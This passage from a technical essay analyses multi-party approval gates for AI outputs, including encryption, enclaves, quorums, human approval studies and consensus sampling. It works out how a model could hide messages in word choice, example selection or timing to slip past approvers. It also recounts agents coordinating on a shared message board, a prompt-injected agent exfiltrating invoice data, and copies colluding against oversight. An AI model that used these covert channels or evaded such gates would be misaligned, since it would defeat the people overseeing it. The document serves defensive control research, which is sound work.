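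The American order also came after the release, so the models were available until the government objected. In the proposed designs, an approver has to agree beforehand, and nothing is released until they do. Anthropic has since said that it will let federal authorities examine new models before release, but Bove does not report that it gave them a veto. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

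Outside evaluators have less power than governments. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company, with more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. Its roadmap sets a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on how governments could support such evaluators. These evaluators could find and report that a control does not work, but they would need a separate power to block a release.

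### Company practice beside the proposed designs

The table compares three of these arrangements with three of the proposed designs. An approver counts as independent if no other approver's employer can give that person orders.

| Arrangement | Independent approvers | Can the operator override it? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party access to weights at Anthropic | None, since both people work for the company | Yes, because it runs the access system | Only through audits |
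| Anthropic's classifiers | None, since the approver is the company's own program | Yes | They can test it, but not confirm that it covers all traffic |
| Restricted access to Mythos and Astra | None, since the developer decides | Yes | Only from how the product behaves |
| Encrypted answers with threshold decryption | *k* of *n* for each answer | Only with help from *k* approvers | Yes, by repeating the encrypted check |
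| Enclave whose key needs a quorum | *k* of *n* when the program starts | Perhaps, by a physical attack | Yes, by attestation, if they trust the manufacturer |
| Equipment that checks signatures | *k* of *n* for each command | No, unless the operator can alter the equipment | They can check the signatures, but have to inspect the equipment |

Audits have some value. Anthropic holds several security certifications that require them, and outside auditors suggested improvements to its first ASL-3 plans. But auditors examine a system only from time to time, and the public has to trust them.

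The company's controls already work with the largest models at full speed, while encrypted execution and three-party computation do not. Enclaves and signature checks require much less computation than those two methods, so computing overhead alone does not explain why the company's controls have no outside approvers. The time people would need to read the answers is a bigger obstacle to adding them.

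None of these Anthropic documents describes a rule, enforced by hardware or cryptography, requiring several parties to approve an individual output before its release. The two-party rule covers access to weights and other sensitive resources, and the classifiers that judge answers belong to one company. Anthropic's practice is not evidence of what OpenAI or Google DeepMind does internally. The limits on Astra restrict who may use its cyber capabilities and don't show how OpenAI guards its weights.

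Two projects in Anthropic's roadmap are its closest work to cryptography on outputs. By October 2026, Anthropic was signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems so that it could detect any alteration. The signatures had exposed one harmless fault. Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether the answers its service produces come from a particular set of weights. Both projects concern where an answer came from, and the signatures are added automatically. To use these projects to control release, Anthropic would have to keep each answer encrypted until outside approvers had added their own signatures or key shares.

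## When outputs can leave by more than one route

A release gate is effective only if every release has to pass through it, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. Outside approvers who held the keys to every answer would control those answers, but a model's outputs also leave its computers by other routes. For example, if the gate blocks an answer but the server's error log keeps a readable copy, anyone who can open the log can read the answer.

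### Ten routes out of an ordinary deployment

An output route is any path by which information or effects leave the system, whether or not anyone intended it. The most obvious route is the model's answers. Models also make tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as search the web or send a payment. Models that write software may make code commits, which save changes to a shared store of source code. Server logs, which record events, and caches, which store results for reuse, are also output routes.

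Information can also leave from inside the model, either as the probabilities it computes at each step for every token in its vocabulary or as activations, the long lists of numbers it passes between its layers. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, may send each other messages. Someone can also copy the weights, and the machines running the model leak information through side channels.

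The table shows which designs cover each route. It omits chip licences because a licence controls whether the chip may compute and does not distinguish one route from another.

| Route | Encrypted execution or computing on shares | Enclave | Signature checks at the receiving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, until the approvers release them | Yes, if the program encrypts them for the approvers | No |
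| Tool calls | Yes, but each call needs its own release | Only if the program holds them back | Yes, if the tool checks |
| Code commits | Yes, but each commit needs its own release | Only if the program holds them back | Yes, if the code store checks |
| Logs | Yes | Only if the program encrypts them or keeps none | No |
| Caches | Yes | Yes, while they stay in protected memory or encrypted | No |
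| Token probabilities | Yes | Only if the program never returns them | No |
| Activations | Yes | Yes, while they stay in protected memory | No |
| Messages between agents | People can't read them, but connected agents can use them | Only if the program controls everything the agents share | Only if the receiving agent's controller checks |
| Weights | Yes, if they are encrypted or shared too | Yes, if no readable copy exists elsewhere | No |
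| Side channels | Yes for encrypted execution; for shares, only if an eavesdropper can't reach enough machines | Mostly no | No |

Encryption covers many routes because even the logs and caches contain only ciphertext, so nobody has to find them all. An enclave computes on readable data, so its program has to handle every exit correctly. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would control everything that leaves the AI chip, including caches and activations, but not a log that other software writes after the data has legitimately left.

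Signing commands protects only equipment that checks the signatures, and some actions also send information out. A web search sends its text to the search company, so a gate that covers only payments and machinery would not stop it. A code commit takes effect later, when the code runs, perhaps on machines and with permissions that the model never had. Approvers therefore have to read the code before it runs, and preferably before the repository accepts it.

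Token probabilities deserve more protection than the text they produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying the token the model chose takes about 17 bits, while the full list of probabilities, at 16 bits each, takes 200 kilobytes. For a 500-token answer, the chosen tokens take about one kilobyte and the probabilities take 100 megabytes. The extra data is useful to anyone who wants to train an imitation of the model.

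Messages between agents became a practical concern in 2026. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up a shared message board and began dividing up work. The messages changed what their recipients did, and OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

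Green compares a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The walls are useful because they force all traffic through the gate, but even with this complete mediation, designers need a way to recognize what should not pass. Operators can't close the gate, because agents need outside information to do useful work. The agents also produce far more data than people could read, so Green expects that other models will have to inspect it.

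### What an approved answer can carry

Suppose an answer has ten places where either of two words would do equally well, such as "big" and "large". That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions with the same meaning. The model can send ten bits by choosing one version, and anyone who knows which word in each pair stands for 0 and which for 1 can read them. An approver would have no reason to refuse any of them.

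In general, a choice among *N* equally acceptable answers can carry

log₂ *N* bits

and *r* releases can carry *r* times as much. With 1,024 versions, each release carries 10 hidden bits, and 1,000 releases carry 10,000. That is 1,250 bytes, enough for a paragraph of 1,250 characters that no approver has read.

This is an upper limit, because the model has to make its choices deliberately and the recipient has to know the code. The recipient could be a person, another model, or the same model reading its own earlier text. But real answers usually contain far more than ten free choices. A 500-token answer with one such choice in every ten tokens can carry 50 bits, so 200 answers would be enough to send the same paragraph.

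Signatures don't stop a model from hiding information in its answer, because the approvers sign the text after the model has chosen it. A gate could use a second program to reword each answer, which would scramble information hidden in the choice of words but preserve any hidden in the choice of content. For example, a model that picks three examples out of ten equally good ones has 120 possible selections, enough to carry almost 7 bits, and rewording doesn't change which examples it picked. The model can also send information through timing, and delaying its answer by a whole number of seconds from zero to seven adds 3 bits.

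### Leaving the AI less to choose

An AI's choice among correct answers can be dangerous even when nobody is waiting for a hidden message. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a sequel to the post on encrypted boxes, Christiano considers a hostile AI, far more intelligent than any person, that could search all the correct answers for the most harmful one. A valid proof of a theorem might also contain a threat that frightens its readers into giving the AI more influence, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

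Christiano's remedy is to have the AI submit its solution to a checking program, which tells people only whether the solution is valid. The program accepts solutions for ten minutes and always reports at the end of the ten minutes, so the AI can't use the timing. People learn one bit from each question. To get a whole proof, written in binary, they proceed as follows:

1. They ask for a proof one bit long. If the AI fails, they ask a fresh copy of it for a proof two bits long, and so on until a copy succeeds.
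2. They ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the AI fails, they ask for one that begins with 1.
3. They keep the digit that worked and find the next one in the same way, until they have the whole proof.

The result is the shortest proof the AI can find or, if several are equally short, the first of them in numerical order. As long as every copy does its best, the AI cannot choose which proof people receive.

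The procedure takes about two questions per bit. A proof of a trillion bits would take two trillion questions, or 38 million years at ten minutes each. Christiano also sketches a much faster version. Because a trillion is about 2⁴⁰, people can find the right length with about 40 questions by halving the range each time. They then add random conditions that each rule out half of all possible proofs. If 1,024 proofs are valid, ten conditions leave about one of them, which removes the ten bits that the AI could have hidden in its choice. People can work out how many conditions to add with another 40 questions or so. The checking program can then release the full proof, because only one proof can pass. Eighty questions at ten minutes each take a little over 13 hours.

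The method's limited usefulness is a much bigger drawback than the extra time it takes. It works only when a program can check the solution, as with a proof or a physical theory that has to fit recorded data, so it can't produce advice, an essay or a business plan. A solution that the AI did not pick may still be harmful if most solutions are. In Christiano's example, almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

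The procedure also depends on the AI's motives. Christiano assumed an AI that cares above all whether people press a reward button before a punishment button, and people would press the reward button only if the AI produced a solution. Readers objected that the copies might cooperate without communicating, by predicting what the others would do. Some copies could pretend to have found nothing, so that people eventually received a proof with a message in it. In the faster version, copies could pretend they could satisfy only a few conditions, which would leave the last copy with many proofs to choose from. Christiano defended the scheme at first, but later added to the post that it "doesn't work at all".

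A yes-or-no report sent at a fixed time carries at most one bit, whatever the AI's motives. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, discusses a similar limit for an oracle, a confined AI that can only answer questions. If the oracle can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a hundred answers carry at most about 158 bits, roughly 20 characters of text. If it can give a probability to three digits, each answer carries up to about 10 bits. Armstrong notes that the extra risk may be worth accepting, since people would have fewer follow-up questions to ask.

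Armstrong also suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. Without a memory of its earlier answers, the oracle would have more difficulty continuing a message from one run to the next. But it could still manipulate people through the content of its answers, for instance by steering them towards one line of research with a series of plausible replies.

Another of Armstrong's checks is to ask several different oracles the same question when they cannot communicate. To deceive people, they would all have to arrive at the same lie independently. The check would not work if the oracles had a message board like the one the OpenAI agents used.

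### Harmless pieces that combine

Two outputs that are harmless separately can combine into something that a gate would have blocked. In an extreme case, Shamir's secret sharing splits a key into shares so that one share alone reveals nothing about the key, and a gate that checks each share separately therefore cannot detect it.

The same problem arises when a laboratory orders DNA in harmless-looking pieces and when a company sells access to a model. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes how an attacker can collect thousands of a model's answers and use them to train a copy at a fraction of the original cost. No single answer would be worth refusing, but together they let the attacker reproduce much of the capability the company was protecting.

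To catch such combinations, a gate needs a record of what each recipient has already received, and it has to check every new output together with that record. After 1,000 releases, a new output could combine with any one of them, any of 499,500 pairs, or any of about 166 million groups of three, so no gate could examine every combination separately. A model acting as the checker could read a short enough record all at once, but it might miss a connection between two items that are far apart.

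A running total needs far fewer resources than a full record. It suits risks that grow with the quantity of output, such as copying a model, but not a dangerous procedure that someone could assemble from five answers. Neither a total nor a full record includes pieces that the recipient got from another company's model. The gate would also have to detect when several customers were the same person or were working together.

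The approvers also need the record of what has been released. Suppose each release needs approval from two of three approvers. Ann and Ben approve the first piece, Ann and Carl the second, and Ben and Carl the third. All three pieces have then been released, but each approver has seen only two of them.

Such a record would contain every sensitive answer the model had given, so it would be a valuable target for thieves. Under encrypted execution, the record can stay encrypted, but the checking program then has to process it without decrypting it, and the check gets slower with every release.

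### An Internet-Draft on model extraction

An attacker might also try to tamper with the record. Sangam Das's *Beyond Attestation* (2026) sets out what a gate needs to keep an accurate count of sensitive releases under attack. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The September 2026 version is not a standard. Drafts lapse after at most six months, and Das intends this one to be informational only. Das is an independent inventor with a commercial interest in the idea. The IETF's record, *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), lists a related patent application with no claims yet granted, and licensing terms that may include a fee.

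The draft covers "sensitive model information", which is information a provider guards more strictly than its ordinary answers. This can include token probabilities, activations, caches and weights. In the version of 31 August, Das defines a release as any point at which such information leaves the provider's protected environment and becomes usable outside it. Copying activations from protected memory into ordinary memory that other programs can read is a release, even if no customer has received them. So is caching or forwarding them outside the protected environment, but moving them between GPUs inside it is not.

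Das's central principle is that permission to compute something is not permission to release it. In the main example, a business partner may receive 100 answers with detailed token probabilities, and has received 99. The next request goes through these steps:

1. The model computes the answer, which stays in the protected environment.
2. The gate checks the model, the type of information, the destination, the current version of the rules and the number of earlier releases.
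3. It raises the protected count from 99 to 100 and creates an approval for this particular release.
4. A final check at the exit verifies the approval and lets the answer out.

If the partner asks for another answer after the hundredth, the model may compute it, but the gate creates no approval, so the answer stays inside. If an attacker replays the approval for the hundredth answer by presenting it again, the gate rejects it because it has recorded that approval as used.

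In a rollback, the attacker restores an old copy of the server's software, in which the count stands at 20. This would work if the count were an ordinary file on the server, so Das requires the count to be kept where restoring old software can't change it, such as in protected hardware. The gate must also reserve each unit of the allowance in one indivisible step. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous requests against a count of 99 and allow both.

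Under Das's requirements, a design fails if the same information can leave through a debugging tool, a diagnostic report, shared memory or another GPU without passing the same check, however good the main gate is. Das asks implementers to list every way out of the protected environment and show how they have closed or controlled each one. This applies the principle of complete mediation to hardware. A program on an ordinary server can apply the same rules and keep a count, but Das warns that it can't give as much assurance about other routes as a check in an enclave or in the chip itself.

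A large service can divide the allowance among its machines, for example by giving each of four machines 25 of the 100 releases, so that thousands of chips don't have to wait to update one counter. One machine may then refuse a request while another still has releases left. A crash between steps 3 and 4 is harder to handle, because it may be unclear whether the answer got out. If the gate restores the allowance, the partner might receive 101 answers, but otherwise the partner might receive only 99. Das leaves the exact recovery procedure to later specifications but rules out restoring an allowance that might already have been used.

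In the example, an automatic check of the rules supplies the approvals. A quorum could supply them instead, and the protections against replay and rollback would be just as necessary.

Das acknowledges the design's limits. Ordinary answers don't go through the strict gate, and Das notes that attackers who have copied leading models have mostly used them. Anything a model can hide in its choice of words would also leave by that route. The provider decides which information is sensitive, so token probabilities are unprotected if the provider sells them to everyone. An attacker who controls the software that labels each output can label a sensitive one as ordinary and avoid the gate, so Das wants the labelling done inside the protected environment.

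The count creates a weakness, because one customer can use up an allowance that several customers share. In an emergency, providers can cancel unused approvals by changing the version number of the rules, but they can't recall anything already released. A long answer may also keep being sent under a cancelled approval unless the gate rechecks the approval during sending.

Nobody has shown how well the design would work in a real service. Das has published a small Python demonstration but says it provides no evidence about speed on GPUs or in large systems. The design also does not by itself eliminate side channels or covert channels. Someone who steals the key that protects the approvals can forge them. Das concedes that an insider with full control of the host computer, or physical possession of the chip, can generally bypass the mechanism.

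## When operators and approvers cannot be trusted

An insider who controls the host computer can bypass Das's counter, and every other design also has people who can defeat it. These people may be operators with physical access to the machines, administrators who can change the gate's code or keys, approvers who collude or give in to threats, or honest approvers who sign something they do not understand. A defence against one of these groups often gives no protection against another.

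### Operators with physical access

An operator can open the case, probe the memory and replace any part. Encrypted execution still protects the output, because neither the machine nor its memory contains the key. Computing on shares works as long as the operator controls too few machines to recover the secrets, which in the two-of-three example means only one. Signature checks work if the equipment that requires them is somewhere else, since the operator of a data centre can't forge the approvals that a synthesizer in another building requires. An enclave may fail against a skilled physical attack, and an ordinary program that counts approvals gives no protection.

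Even under encrypted execution, the operator can refuse to run the model or can delete its answer. The operator can also keep the ciphertext of every rejected answer and wait for the key to leak. Approvers can limit this danger by creating a new key each month and destroying their shares of the old one.

### Administrators who can change the gate

If the gate counts signatures, an administrator can bypass it without touching the hardware, either by lowering the required number from three to zero or by adding three keys of their own to the list of approvers. In the scheme Porechna proposes, the component that checks approvals holds no secret, so an intruder there can't forge an authorization that another system would accept. But if that component also opens the gate, the intruder can make it do so without any authorization.

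Threshold decryption holds up better because changing the gate's program can't decrypt an answer. An enclave with a quorum also holds up if the administrator can't add a new program to the approved list alone.

Changing the gate should therefore require at least as many approvals as a release does. If a release needs three of five approvers but one administrator can install an update alone, an attacker will target the administrator, and the effective quorum is one. The same applies to enrolling new approvers and restoring keys from a backup.

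### Approvers who collude or give in to threats

When enough approvers agree to a bad release, the approval check in every design lets it through, because their signatures and key shares are genuine. Designers can still make such a release require more conspirators. With threshold decryption, the approvers also need the ciphertext, so they must involve someone on the operator's side. An enclave can also block any answer that failed the checking program, so even unanimous approvers can't release it unless they can change the program too.

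Someone who threatens an approver may demand a single approval or the key itself. The key is more useful because it can be used again for later releases. If the key is in a hardware security module (HSM), the blackmailer has to coerce the approver again for every release. Standard HSMs give Porechna's scheme only part of this protection. They can hold an approver's signing key, but the key shares have to be kept in separate software unless the HSM has custom firmware.

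Honest approvers who misunderstand what they sign defeat every design. The mechanism has worked correctly, and it has released something dangerous.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose that a release needs three of five approvers and that an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance that the attacker gets exactly three is

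10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%

Getting exactly four adds 0.045% and getting all five adds 0.001%, for a total of 0.86%. A single approver would fail 10% of the time, so the quorum cuts the risk to less than a tenth of that.

The result changes if one event can compromise everyone at once. All five may use the same model of signing device, work for the same employer, or live in a country where one court order can compel them. If such an event has a probability of 2%, the total risk is

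2% + 98% × 0.86% = 2.8%

The same sum gives the chance that absent approvers block a legitimate release. If each of five approvers is unavailable 10% of the time, three or more are unavailable at once 0.86% of the time. If a network failure also cuts off all five 2% of the time, that figure rises to 2.8%. The table compares four rules for five approvers.

| Approvals required | Attacker gets enough approvers | The same, with a 2% common cause | Independent absences block a release |
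|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 8.1% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41% |

No threshold brings the total risk below the 2% risk from a common cause, and requiring unanimity blocks 41% of legitimate releases. Requiring approval from five of nine people cuts the independent risk to 0.09%, but the total is still 2.1%. Keeping five approvers and halving the common-cause risk lowers the total to 1.8%. Choosing five approvers with different devices, employers and governments is therefore better than recruiting four more who share them.

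These percentages are only illustrative. A real organization would find the common cause especially hard to estimate, because it includes events that nobody has thought of.

### What people approve when an AI agent asks

Most recent evidence on human approval comes from AI agents that ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

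Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people with more to lose may do better.

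The people and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Based on the published totals, people caught 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

Approvers do worse when a request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Human approvers therefore also face the problem of harmless pieces that combine into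 something harmful.

The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four versions of such requests. The volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
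| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving people more information made a large difference. Rearranging that information brought a further gain, but this may be due to chance, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Rearranging made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

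In Yan's preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. In a second group, a model handled some of the routine actions and referred all seven excessive ones to the participant, who approved 46.1% of them.

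A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups said they felt in control, so approvers' confidence is a poor measure of how well a gate works.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

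*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, so an approver who refuses a request may soon face the same action in a different form. An attacker could also wear approvers down by flooding them with requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models attention as a limited supply that each request depletes, but has not tested the model on people.

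Experts who decide a few important cases will probably do better than these volunteers and testers. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the collected studies found this bias and four did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found the bias used paid online workers, who answered unfamiliar questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

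Requiring approval from a majority improves safety only when each approver catches more than half of the dangerous requests, because a majority vote makes the more common verdict even more common. Among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, those who saw only a short description approved 55% of unsafe requests. If five such people judged independently and three approvals were enough, they would approve 59%. With the best version of the request, each person approved 24.2%, and the same quorum would approve 9.5%. Approvers who all read the same misleading description will also make the same mistakes.

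### Comparing the probabilities of several models

Models don't get tired, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes combining different models without asking any of them whether an answer is safe. The method, consensus sampling, compares how likely each model was to write the answer. A model can calculate this probability for any text by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token.

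Inspecting outputs is not enough, because a model can hide a message in an ordinary picture, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that are provably undetectable from the output alone. A trustworthy model would still be very unlikely to produce exactly that picture, so comparing probabilities can expose it.

The designers of a gate choose *k* models and assume that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. They also set a maximum number of rounds, *R*. The gate then works as follows:

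1. It picks one of the models at random and has it write an answer.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the *k* models would write that answer.
3. It divides the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and releases the answer with a probability equal to the result.
4. If it doesn't release the answer, it starts again. After *R* unsuccessful rounds it abstains, meaning that it releases nothing.

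Suppose there are two models, one honest and one hostile, and *s* is 1. There are only three possible answers, and the third is harmful.

| Answer | Honest model | Hostile model | Chance of release once written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary answer | 50% | 30% | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Second ordinary answer | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answer | 0.1% | 70% | 0.1 ÷ 35.05 = 0.3% |

Releasing the output of a randomly chosen model would release the harmful answer 35% of the time. Consensus sampling with five rounds reduces that to 0.28%. The gate releases the first ordinary answer 83% of the time and abstains 17% of the time. Because the hostile model would never write the second ordinary answer, the gate never releases it, even though nothing is wrong with it.

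Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe answers, the chance of releasing one is at most

*R* × the average risk of the *s* safest models

In the example this is 5 × 0.1%, or 0.5%. The proof doesn't require anyone to define "unsafe". The unsafe models can also influence a released answer by at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits, which limits hidden messages. With five rounds that is about 2.6 bits, compared with the ten bits a model could hide in ten free choices of a word. But the limit applies to each prompt separately, so a model could still send a longer message over many prompts.

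### When the gate abstains

The chance of abstaining is

(1 − *Z*)*ᴿ*

where *Z* measures how much the models' likely answers overlap. To find it, one averages the *s* smallest probabilities for each possible answer and adds up these averages. In the example it is 0.3 + 0 + 0.001 = 0.301. Raising *R* makes the gate abstain less often but weakens the bound on harm.

Long texts are a serious difficulty, because even two safe models overlap very little on them. If two models differ only in that one writes "big" instead of "large" 60% of the time and the other 40%, their answers overlap by 80% when the text contains one such choice. With 100 independent choices, the overlap is about 4%, and a gate with ten rounds would abstain 64% of the time. The method therefore suits yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas, much better than essays. *Towards Provably Secure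 Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often, but does so by sometimes releasing one of the best candidates that already failed the test.

If the gate uses two models, a hostile one can make it abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the honest one writes. A safe majority prevents this if its members' output distributions overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9*ᴿ*, or about 12% for 20 rounds.

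Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. The method never released a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four. They were checking that the method works as predicted, not testing it against a clever opponent. The hostile source was easy to detect because it gave its own picture a probability of one. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

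The gate also needs every model's probabilities, which companies have good reason to keep secret from competitors. Rival developers would probably want to run the comparison in an enclave.

The bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is very small. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai gives the example of models that attackers can trick perhaps 5% of the time. Multiplying that by ten gives a limit of 50%, which is too high to be much use. Some tricks also work on many models, so there may be no safe model for a prompt that uses one. The method is better suited to a backdoor that someone has planted in a minority of the models.

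### Limiting how often validators fail together

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) ask models for a verdict on changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, and try to choose models that fail on different cases. In one of their examples, an agent that has to free disk space finds a folder of backups called "active", misunderstands the name, and proposes deleting the database's only usable backups. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access rules allow it.

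Each proposal goes to two, four or seven validators, depending on how much damage it could do. The validators are AI models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They run in isolation, can read but not change the system, and sign their votes. The gate makes the change only if the weighted approvals reach a threshold, no validator in a critical role has cast a confident veto, and no two validators are too likely to fail together. The gate also reruns the validator selection itself, so a dishonest coordinator can't substitute a panel more likely to approve.

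He and Yu measure shared failure by the correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when two validators' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If each validator is wrong with probability *p*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two validators are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second validator adds nothing. The system allows less correlation between validators for riskier changes.

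He and Yu tested the system on invented scenarios. The full system approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes and wrongly rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. The typical check took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds. A single agent that reviewed its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a quorum of validators that all used the same model approved 21.0%. That quorum used a small, fast model, so its poor result may partly reflect weaker judgement. A fairer comparison is the full system without its diversity requirement, which approved 6.9%.

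In a simulation where the validators' failures were fully correlated, the full system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. An attacker might cause such failures with one hidden instruction, because all the validators read the same proposal and evidence. He and Yu take their correlations from earlier mistakes on 100 scenarios in three fields, which provide little evidence about rare failures and may not apply to a new attack. Limiting the correlation between pairs of validators also doesn't determine how often three or more fail together.

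Both methods depend on some models not sharing the others' failures. Consensus sampling assumes that enough models are safe on the given prompt, while Semantic Quorum Assurance assumes that past correlations predict future ones. Models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text. He and Yu also assume that the gate's host computer is trustworthy and that nobody has stolen its keys, so diverse validators do not protect against a dishonest administrator.

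### Who should hold the keys

A company or government that alone held the keys to a very capable AI could keep the benefits for itself. Spreading the keys among several institutions or states prevents this only if no single group holds enough of them to release or block an answer.

Under a three-of-five rule, releasing and blocking both take three approvers, so limiting each employer or government to two seats prevents any of them from doing either alone. Under a four-of-five rule, two approvers can block a release, so a government with two seats would have a veto. The operator should hold as few shares as possible, because it already has the encrypted answers.

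Spreading approvers more widely makes agreement harder, and rival governments could use their vetoes as leverage, as with chip licences. Requiring fewer approvals weakens those vetoes but makes it easier for a dangerous answer to be released.

Splitting the keys among several approvers also slows releases. Suppose five approvers each take a day on average to respond, with independent, exponentially distributed delays. The third approval then arrives after about 19 hours on average, and the fifth after about 55. That delay is acceptable for a weekly decision about a new model, but it may be too long for a warning about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in hospital computers.

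That creates pressure for an emergency override. If one official holds an override key and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing it, the independent risk under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.86% to 1.8%, however carefully the five approvers guard their own keys. A safer override would require two people other than the five approvers and would release a single answer to named recipients. Stopping a release can require fewer approvals than allowing one, because a wrongly delayed answer can usually go out later, while nobody can recall a dangerous one. This reasoning is weaker for a system that hospitals already depend on, because a wrongful stop can also do irreversible harm.
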